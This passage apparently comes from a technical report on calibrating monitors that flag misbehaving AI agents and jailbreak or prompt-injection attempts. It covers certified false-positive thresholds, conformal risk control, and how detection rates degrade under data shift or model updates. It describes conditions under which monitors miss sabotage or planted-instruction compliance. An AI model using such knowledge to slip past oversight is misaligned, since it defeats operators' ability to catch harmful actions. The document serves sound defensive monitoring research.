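The predicted gain is positive only if the failure rate p exceeds d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of tasks, and the researchers estimated r at 12% and d at 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest gain among the four versions they tried was 2.8 points.

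For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the critic lowered the agent's success rate at every threshold tested from 0.4 to 0.9. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, compared with 57% without the critic. Interrupting at random, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the interruption itself. On HotPotQA, it came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer.

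Even with perfect predictions, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised the success rate only from 57% to 64.7%. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it to 68%.

Goel and colleagues found a similar problem with probes that detected planted errors almost perfectly. The probes' AUROC for predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong was between 0.47 and 0.53. In 65 test runs with one Qwen model, regenerating the previous step after an alarm corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 correct answers wrong. Generating four alternatives and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four answers and made one wrong. Asking the model to check its work changed no outcomes.

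These studies measure task success, but stopping sabotage can be worthwhile even if it spoils some harmless work. Suppose the monitor in the running example interrupts every flagged trajectory, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. If it prevents half of the misbehaviour it catches and ruins a tenth of the harmless tasks it interrupts, the operator prevents 40 bad outcomes a day and loses about 100 harmless tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented. If the monitor instead alerts a reviewer while the agent keeps working, it ruins no tasks, but the reviewer may act too late.

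Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before turning it on. This can give a rough idea of the damage to ordinary work if enough runs succeed. With a success rate of about 11%, 50 tasks provide only five or six successes from which to estimate d. If misbehaviour occurs once in 1,000 trajectories, the pilot will probably contain none, so the operator would need staged cases of misbehaviour to measure how often the intervention prevents harm.

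## How much data a claimed false-positive rate needs

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) is an estimate, because it comes from a sample of harmless trajectories. If the calibration set has 200 of them, at most two can score above the threshold, so the threshold depends entirely on the few highest scores. A different 200 trajectories would give a different threshold and a different FPR in live use.

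### How far the true rate can be from 1%

By the counting rule given earlier, the threshold for 200 negatives is the third-highest score. The true FPR is the share of all harmless trajectories, including those outside the sample, that exceed this score. The table gives its likely range for several sample sizes, assuming that the trajectories are independent:

| Calibration negatives | Number above the threshold | True FPR in 95% of calibration sets | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
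|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.24% to 5.4% | 74% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.31% to 3.6% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.82% to 1.2% | 53% |

With 200 negatives, the operator in the running example could get between about 310 and 3,600 false alarms a day, which would take 26 to 300 hours to review.

Tong, Feng and Li found the same problem in a simulation for *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). They drew 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 negatives, and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the sample's negatives exceeded it. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Estimating the FPR by cross-validation did no better.

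Thresholds in published medical research also vary widely. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* cites a review of 27 studies in which researchers chose 17 different cutoffs, between 7 and 27, for the same depression questionnaire. Small samples are one reason, and one of the studies had only six positive cases.

### Deriving a certified threshold

A certified threshold includes a safety margin that keeps the true FPR within the target with a stated confidence. Let m be the number of independent calibration negatives, α the target FPR, and δ the accepted chance that the true FPR exceeds α. The monitor raises an alarm when a score is strictly above the r-th highest calibration score, so setting the threshold means choosing r.

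Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold is below t, which happens when fewer than r of the m calibration scores exceed t. Each score exceeds t with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j), for j from 0 to r − 1

If the scores are continuous, the true FPR follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(m + 1). This is because each calibration score has a share of all harmless cases that score above it. These m shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true FPR is the r-th smallest of them. The ranges in the table above come from this distribution.

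The evaluator chooses the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. This choice depends only on m, α and δ, so the evaluator can make it before seeing any scores.

The highest calibration score (r = 1) is the strictest threshold this method offers. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^m, which is the chance that no calibration score exceeds t. Requiring it to be at most δ gives the minimum sample size:

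m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Target FPR | Negatives needed at 95% confidence | Negatives needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the minimum is roughly 3/α.

Tong and colleagues derived this rule for Neyman–Pearson classification, which maximizes the true-positive rate (TPR) while keeping the FPR within a limit. Their procedure trains a classifier on half of the negatives and sets the threshold on the other half, so it works with any classifier that produces a score. Their paper swaps two of its example minimum sample sizes. The correct minimums are 29 negatives for a 10% target at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% target at 90% confidence.

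The minimum sample is enough to certify a threshold, but the margin is then large and the monitor misses more misbehaviour than necessary. The next table applies a 1% target at 95% confidence to the running example, with the normally distributed scores used in the previous section:

| Calibration negatives | Threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 68% |
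| 1,000 | 5th-highest | 0.50% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 21st-highest | 0.70% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest | 0.84% | 78% |

With a threshold at exactly 1% FPR, the TPR would be 80%. A threshold certified with 299 negatives therefore catches about 12 fewer of each day's 100 positives, and one certified with 10,000 negatives catches about two fewer.

### When there are too few negatives

If even the highest calibration score can't meet the target, the correct output is no threshold. Gao applied this rule at 95% confidence to four tests of activation monitors. The last column below follows from the formula for r = 1:

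| Test | Independent negatives | Threshold for a 5% limit | Threshold for a 10% limit | Lowest FPR the set could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | Highest score | 3rd-highest | 4.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12th-highest | 28th-highest | 0.8% |
| Prompt injection | 100 | 2nd-highest | 5th-highest | 3.0% |
| Browser agents | 23 | None | None | 12.2% |

Only the refusal test had enough negatives to certify a 1% FPR. In the browser test, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but 23 negatives were too few to certify either FPR limit. Gao's procedure then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than as an FPR of 0%, which would be misleading.

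The evaluator can then collect more negatives or accept a higher FPR or lower confidence. More steps from the same runs don't help, because m is the number of independent units.

A shortage of negatives is mostly a problem for researchers, since the operator in the running example sees 299 trajectories in less than five minutes. The operator doesn't need labels either, because it can certify that at most 1% of all trajectories, good or bad, raise an alarm. False alarms are then also at most 1% of all trajectories, and since 99.9% of trajectories are benign, the FPR is at most 1%/0.999, or 1.001%. But five minutes of traffic may contain many runs of the same few tasks, so the operator should sample different tasks over a longer period.

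### Tied scores

The Beta distribution is exact only for continuous scores. If scores can tie, the guarantee still holds as long as the monitor raises an alarm only on scores strictly above the threshold, because excluding ties at the threshold can only lower the FPR.

Using a certified threshold can greatly reduce the number of detections. For the earlier monitor with whole-number scores, 6 of 1,000 negatives have the maximum score of 10. The certified threshold for a 1% FPR is the fifth-highest score, which is 10. No case can score above 10, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

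Raising an alarm on scores of 10 would give a measured FPR of 0.6%, but the 95% upper limit on the true FPR would be about 1.2%. Scores with more decimal places would avoid most ties. An early version of Gao's code counted ties as alarms, but correcting this changed no decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

### Exact intervals for the true-positive rate

Positives are usually much scarcer than negatives. Suppose a monitor catches 16 of 20 test positives, a TPR of 80%. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true TPR runs from 56% to 94%. The lower limit is the TPR at which the chance of catching 16 or more would be only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the TPR at which the chance of catching 16 or fewer would be 2.5%.

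The usual normal approximation gives 62% to 98%, which is too high at both ends. It fails when the monitor catches all 20, giving an interval of 100% to 100% instead of the exact 83% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even with exact intervals, measuring a TPR of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 positives.

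The same method gives a usable interval when a test produces no false alarms, whereas the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. In Gao's prompt-injection test, one monitor raised no false alarms on 75 negative cases and caught 2 of 38 positive ones. The exact 95% intervals are 0% to 4.8% for the FPR and 0.6% to 17.8% for the TPR.

These intervals are reliable only if the evaluator set the threshold on separate data, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* notes for antibody tests. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that choosing the best cutoff on the test sample itself overstated the questionnaire's TPR by an average of 6.4 points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000.

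### Adding the uncertainty in the threshold

The interval from 56% to 94% is for the monitor's TPR at its actual threshold. A claim about its TPR at 1% FPR is more uncertain, because the true FPR at that threshold may not be 1%. In the running example, a threshold set on 200 negatives has a true FPR of 0.31% to 3.6%, as calculated above. The corresponding TPRs range from 67% to 91%, and adding more positives would not narrow this range.

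For a TPR measured on n₊ positives at a threshold set on n₋ separate negatives, the two sources of error add up approximately as follows:

variance ≈ TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₊ + LR² × α × (1 − α) / n₋

LR is the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold, which converts an error in the FPR into an error in the TPR. In the running example it is about 10.5 at 1% FPR, so an FPR that is 0.1 points too high raises the TPR by about one point. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

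| Positives | Negatives | Error from the positives | Error from the threshold | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

With 200 harmless cases and 200 cases of misbehaviour, most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold, so collecting more harmless cases would help more than collecting more misbehaviour. The formula is only a rough guide when few harmless cases score above the threshold.

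Tong and colleagues avoid the approximation by plotting a band instead of a single ROC curve. For each possible threshold, the band combines a high-confidence upper limit on the FPR with exact lower and upper limits on the TPR.

The method can also limit missed detections. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a miss was worse than a false alarm and only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. For one classifier, they judged that they could limit misses to about 20%, with 90% confidence, if they accepted false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations. An evaluator needs at least 14 positives to certify with 95% confidence that a monitor's TPR is at least 80%, and with only 14, the threshold must be just below their lowest score.

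### Controlling the average rate

Conformal risk control needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the FPR on average over the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, while a certified threshold limits it for at least 95% of them.

Suppose there are m calibration negatives and one new harmless case, without ties. If all m + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new case has the same chance of holding each rank. It exceeds the r-th highest calibration score only if it ranks among the top r of the m + 1 cases, which has probability r/(m + 1). The rule therefore chooses the largest r that satisfies:

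r / (m + 1) ≤ α

For a 1% target, 99 negatives are enough. But with that minimum, the true FPR exceeds 1% in 37% of calibration sets and exceeds 3% in about one in 20. The table compares three rules for 1,000 negatives and a 1% target:

| Rule | Threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of the sample above the threshold | 11th-highest score | 1.1% | 58% |
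| Conformal risk control | 10th-highest | 1.0% | 46% |
| Certified at 95% confidence | 5th-highest | 0.5% | 3% |

An average guarantee suits an operator who recalibrates every week on new data, because weeks with too many false alarms offset weeks with too few. If one threshold stays in use for a year, an unlucky calibration set means too many false alarms all year.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. This works well for a target of 10%, where the true false-positive rate falls between 8.2% and 11.9% in 95% of calibration sets. For a target of 1%, the range is 0.48% to 1.7%, so the true rate could be about half the target or nearly twice it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true rate as α(1 − α)/(m + 2) for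 a target α and m calibration cases, so with m fixed, the error relative to the target grows as the target shrinks.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the two guarantees are closely related. Both thresholds come from the same ranked list of scores. With 1,000 negatives, the conformal rule with a target of 0.5% picks the fifth-highest score, which is also the certified threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

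In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. In one experiment, they set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average stayed within the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

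The FPR meets the condition on the loss because raising the threshold never adds a false alarm. The share of alarms that are false does not meet it, because raising the threshold can remove true alarms and so increase that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail badly for losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these losses, if adding or removing one calibration case has little effect on the chosen threshold.

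### Calibrating on whole sequences

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer and colleagues applied both kinds of guarantee to text as a language model writes it. Their monitor flags a sequence as soon as any step's safety score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on the share of safe sequences with at least one flagged step, so the guarantee accounts for how false alarms accumulate over a sequence, regardless of how the steps depend on each other.

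The scores came from separate models that judge the text, not from activation probes. One task was to detect wrong maths solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. When the evaluator limits false alarms, only safe sequences, here the correct solutions, count towards m. Certifying a 1% FPR for Mistral would therefore take about 1,150 solutions to get 299 correct ones.

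Both rules met their guarantees in the experiments. The average-rate rule caught more wrong solutions than the high-confidence rule, as expected from its looser threshold. The researchers also tested two other, more complex methods that combine evidence over the steps. One of these exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%. The complex methods generally caught more wrong solutions than the simple thresholds but flagged them later. The simple thresholds flagged the wrong solutions they caught about halfway through.

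Even with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, a weak score can miss many errors. When the researchers scored Mistral's solutions with the model's own token probabilities instead of an external judge, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false-alarm rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

These results are only indirect evidence for probe-based monitors that need an FPR of 1%. The targets in the token-probability test ran from 5% to 50%, and the paper doesn't state the size of its calibration sets. Its high-confidence rule uses the general Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, although *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial calculation whenever each case is either right or wrong. With 1,000 calibration negatives and a 1% target at 95% confidence, the general bound allows three false alarms and the exact calculation allows four.

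### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What it limits | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold | The true FPR, with stated confidence | Calibration and future negatives are independent and come from the same distribution |
| Conformal risk control | The FPR averaged over calibration sets | Calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, and the loss is bounded and can only fall as the threshold rises |
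| Exact binomial interval | The range of plausible TPRs or FPRs | Test cases are independent and played no part in setting the threshold |

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and Gao points out that it isn't enough to certify a threshold. If all the calibration runs come from one customer, they may be exchangeable with that customer's next run, but they can't bound the FPR across all customers. None of the methods requires normally distributed scores or a good probe, but all of them can fail if the harmless work changes after calibration.

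The guarantees for a threshold also assume that the evaluator chose the probe and its combining rule on separate data, as recommended earlier. If an evaluator instead certifies thresholds for 20 probes on the same negatives and keeps the probe that catches the most misbehaviour, the choice favours probes whose thresholds happen to be too low, and the 95% confidence no longer applies to the chosen probe. Dividing δ by 20 restores the 95% confidence but raises the minimum for a 1% FPR from 299 negatives to 597.

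## Whether a fixed threshold holds on new data

A monitor with a carefully set threshold can still miss its target on new data. Gao separates three causes, which need different remedies:

| Cause | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few negatives | The calibration set supports only a very strict threshold, or none | More independent harmless cases |
| Overlapping scores | Some harmless cases score as high as misbehaviour, so any threshold that meets the FPR target misses many positives | A better probe |
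| A change in the data | Scores move after calibration, so a different share of harmless cases exceeds the threshold | A new threshold, if the scores still separate the classes |

A certified threshold allows for the first cause. It can't reduce overlap, and its guarantee no longer holds once the harmless cases change.

### How AUROC can hide a shift

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless cases pass a fixed threshold. The table applies such shifts to the running example, with normally distributed scores and a threshold of 2.33:

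| Change in every score | FPR | False alarms per day | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 44 | 44% | 0.99 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 235 | 63% | 0.99 |
| None | 1% | 999 | 80% | 0.99 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 3,390 | 91% | 0.99 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 9,230 | 97% | 0.99 |

An upward shift swamps the reviewers, while a downward shift makes their work easier and lets more misbehaviour through.

Real changes rarely shift both classes' scores equally, but AUROC can also change only slightly when just the harmless scores shift. If they rise by 1 and the bad trajectories' scores don't change, the FPR still reaches 9.2%, while AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.94. Similarly, increasing the standard deviation of the harmless scores from 1 to 1.3 raises the FPR to 3.7% and lowers AUROC to 0.97.

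Sometimes only the positives change, so the FPR stays on target while the TPR falls. This happened when attackers wrote their requests to Gemini as stories. Measuring the FPR again would not reveal this failure.

### Four tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao tested activation monitors in four settings, two of which use existing datasets. In one of these two, the monitor's task is to recognise high-stakes inputs. In the other, it is to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B has written anything, whether the model will refuse a request.

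The other two settings use Qwen2.5-7B as an agent. In AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, the monitor reads the agent's activations just after a tool returns a planted instruction and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent operates customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

Gao split the data by request, case or task template. For AgentDojo, this gave 345 cases for training, 119 for calibration and 119 for testing, with no user task in more than one set. The refusal data kept their published split, which has some overlap. Gao then certified thresholds for FPR limits of 5% and 10%, fixed them, and applied them to the test data.

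Each test compared three monitors. The first used only information visible in the conversation, such as word patterns, and in three of the tests it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model. The second used only activations, and the third combined the two.

| Test | Monitor | AUROC | FPR, 5% limit | TPR, 5% limit | FPR, 10% limit | TPR, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible information | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
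| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Visible information | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| | Combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Prompt injection | Visible information | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
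| Browser agents | Visible information | 0.850 | No threshold | | | |
| | Activations | 0.874 | No threshold | | | |
| | Combined | 0.871 | No threshold | | | |

On high-stakes inputs, the combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at the 5% false-positive rate (FPR) limit. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the small calibration set. That set had only 69 negatives, so the certified threshold was the highest calibration score, and the realized FPR was 0.7%, far below the limit. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor with this AUROC would catch about 48% of positives at an FPR of 0.7% and 78% at 5%.

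Overlap matters more in the refusal test. The calibration set had 372 negatives, so the safety margin was small. Without it, the activation monitor's TPR at the 5% limit would have been 75% instead of 72%. Gao later moved more of the data into calibration, but this didn't solve the problem.

The refusal results don't depend on the 207 of 969 test requests that also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor caught 71% of refusals at the 5% FPR limit, with an actual FPR of 2.1%. Its TPR was still 8.3 percentage points higher than that of the monitor without activations (95% interval 4.9 to 11.7).

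The prompt-injection test shows signs of a change in the data. Thresholds set for a 10% limit gave FPRs of 18.7% to 20.0%. The activation monitor's threshold, the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, should produce about four false alarms on 75 negative cases, but it produced 14. Gao calculates a 0.17% chance of 14 or more if all the cases were independent and came from one distribution.

That probability is likely too low, because AgentDojo combines each user task with several planted instructions, so some cases share a task. But an excess this large is hard to dismiss as chance. The monitor that doesn't use activations missed the target by as much, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

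The browser test has no FPR or TPR because, as noted earlier, its 23 calibration negatives were too few to certify a threshold.

Gao also gives an example where choosing by AUROC would have selected the worse monitor. In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained the activation monitor to maximise the area under the ROC curve only up to an FPR of 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified 10% limit the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%.

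This is a counterexample rather than evidence for a better training method. Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar run aimed at the 5% limit reduced the TPR from 72% to 57%.

### One attempt or ten

The AgentDojo results depend heavily on how many attempts count as one case. From the ten attempts at each case, Gao took the highest score among the safe ones to measure false alarms and the highest among the unsafe ones to measure detections. A case with both kinds of attempt counts in both rates. Gao then repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case, setting new thresholds each time:

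| Attempts per case | Cases with a safe / an unsafe attempt | Visible information, 5% limit: FPR / TPR | Combined, 5% limit: FPR / TPR | Visible information, 10% limit: FPR / TPR | Combined, 10% limit: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 / 14 | 0% / 36% | 0% / 14% | 8.8% / 64% | 11.8% / 64% |
| 3 | 55 / 31 | 3.6% / 19% | 0% / 0% | 12.7% / 74% | 10.9% / 71% |
| 5 | 66 / 33 | 1.5% / 9% | 0% / 3% | 12.1% / 67% | 10.6% / 67% |
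| 10 | 75 / 38 | 2.7% / 5% | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% | 20.0% / 58% |

At the 5% limit, the monitor without activations caught five of 14 positive cases with one attempt each, but only two of 38 with ten attempts each. More attempts give each harmless case more chances to score highly, which tends to raise the threshold. The evidence of a shift also depends on the number of attempts. With one to five, the realized FPR at the 10% limit was between 8.8% and 12.7%, much closer to the target than with ten.

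With only one attempt per case, the combined monitor's TPR at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. An operator whose agent runs each task once can't use the ten-attempt results to predict the monitor's false alarms.

In Gao's comparison, a monitor that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. These results use different units, since the AUROC is calculated over 602 individual attempts and the TPR over cases with up to ten attempts each.

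The main activation monitor, which reads the last token, has an AUROC by case of 0.803 and a TPR of 5%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, this AUROC corresponds to a TPR of only about 20% at an FPR of 2%, the average FPR that this certified threshold should give. The monitor's TPR is still low, but the gap is smaller than it appeared in the first comparison.

### Three levels of claim

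Gao uses these results to separate three claims that a researcher might make about a probe:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Tests that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible signal | A probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well | All four |
| Added predictive value | Activations improve on a capable monitor with the same visible information at the same moment, and the interval for the gain excludes zero | High-stakes inputs and refusals |
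| Valid alarm policy | A locked threshold meets the FPR limit and a minimum TPR, with a required number of test cases set in advance | None |

The second claim is narrow because a model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the input lacks. If adding activations helps, the probe has extracted information that the comparison monitor missed, but a stronger text-based monitor might find it too.

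For the third claim, Gao required a TPR of at least 80% at both FPR limits. The 80% minimum is a project rule, and an operator might reasonably want a monitor that catches 72% of positives with few false alarms. No required number of test cases was set in advance for the high-stakes and refusal tests, so they also could not have supported the third claim at any TPR.

Gao's single-author study covers too few settings to estimate how often activation monitors fail. Both agent tests used one layer of a single 7B model. The AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack and had 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. The other two tests reused benchmarks on which Gao had already seen results.

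### New kinds of input

A threshold can also fail because the calibration prompts don't resemble real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors on four chat models. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection from real chatbot users. They also tried thresholds set on other ToxicChat prompts. For the linear probes, the results were:

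| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 77% | 40% |

The ToxicChat thresholds brought the FPR down to 4% or less on the first three models, but the mean TPR over 12 attack families fell by 20 to 36 points on the four models. Reporting the Dolly threshold's TPR as the "TPR at 5% FPR" would have greatly overstated what the probe could catch on real traffic.

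Chance doesn't explain the high FPRs. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a 200-prompt calibration set could plausibly produce an FPR of up to about 9%, and all four probes exceeded that. The probes had trained on other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which may have made Dolly a particularly easy calibration set.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with a probe for memorised text in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026). The probe's threshold was set so that 10% of positions in the Pile, a large collection of training text, scored above it. On held-out Pile text, 10.1% of positions scored above it, compared with 3.8% in answers with many numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. These are rates over all positions rather than FPRs, because nobody had labelled which positions contained memorised text.

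### After a model update

A probe depends on how one version of a model represents its inputs. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models in up to 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes. The tests covered six layers, four detection tasks and five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations with less precision, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning caused drops that large much more often, in 43% of comparisons with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 54% with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

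The task mattered too:

| What the probe detects | Comparisons with an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 | Median change in AUROC | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR | Median change in TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes requests | 21% | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
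| Requests to refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The high-stakes probes lost little AUROC but had the largest median fall in TPR at 1% FPR. The estimate of that fall is rough because a test set with at most 150 negatives allows only one false positive at this FPR. The 2,520 comparisons are also far from independent, since they reuse two models and four datasets.

The updated model's activations usually still contained the information the probe needed. Across 42 comparisons, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 comparisons that needed repair, this either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought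 AUROC above 0.70.

Duan doesn't report the FPR at the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured it for probes that detect harmful prompts. They set thresholds for a 1% FPR on one version of a model and applied both probe and threshold to a later version. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets. Five of the 18 results show the range:

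| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base model to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.1 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
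| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the operator in the running example would get about 15,100 false alarms a day. In the last row, false alarms almost disappeared, but the probe missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 results.

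The FPR at least doubled in ten results and at least halved in one. But many of these updates turn a base model into a chat model, which an operator with a monitor already running would not usually do. In the eight updates between successive chat models or stages of chat training, the FPR doubled once and fell sharply once.

Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores largely explained the changes in FPR. In their second set of updates, adjusting the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons. Adjusting the mean alone did so in 73%. However, the FPR changed little in many of these comparisons. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, adjusting both predicted the change to within that factor in 77% of cases, and adjusting the mean alone did so in 41%.

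They also tested how Duan's kind of repair affects the threshold. With one way of fitting the map, the FPR was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine results for each of three groups of updates. With another, it was off by that much in three to six of the nine. The repair can therefore preserve the ranking without returning the FPR to its target.

These studies of updates all used models with at most 9 billion parameters and scored single prompts. They don't measure how thresholds for long agent trajectories behave after an update.

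### Tracking the alarm rate

An operator can monitor the overall alarm rate without labelling any trajectories. When misbehaviour is rare, this rate stays close to the FPR. The running example has about 1,079 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 33 if trajectories are independent. A rise in the FPR from 1% to 1.2% would add 200 alarms a day, enough to notice within a day. Related trajectories make the count vary more, so past daily counts give a better estimate of the normal variation.

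The alarm rate is much less useful for tracking missed misbehaviour. If the monitor stopped detecting misbehaviour altogether and the FPR stayed the same, it would raise only 80 fewer alarms a day. To measure the TPR, the operator needs labelled positives, such as staged cases of misbehaviour to rerun after each update.

A rise in alarms may also mean that agents are misbehaving more often. Reading a random sample of alarms can distinguish this from a rise in false alarms. Precision rises from 7.4% to about 19% if misbehaviour triples, but falls to about 2.6% if false alarms triple.

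Before deploying an updated model, the operator can run it on stored harmless cases and count the alarms. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, this check identified 94% of the layers at which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria found only 2% of the affected layers.

### Recalibrating on recent data

If the FPR has changed, the operator can use the same stored cases to set a new threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts, and the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine results. Recalibrating requires only one pass through the updated model. But the new threshold doesn't always restore the old TPR. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the TPR was 40% before the update and 35% after recalibration.

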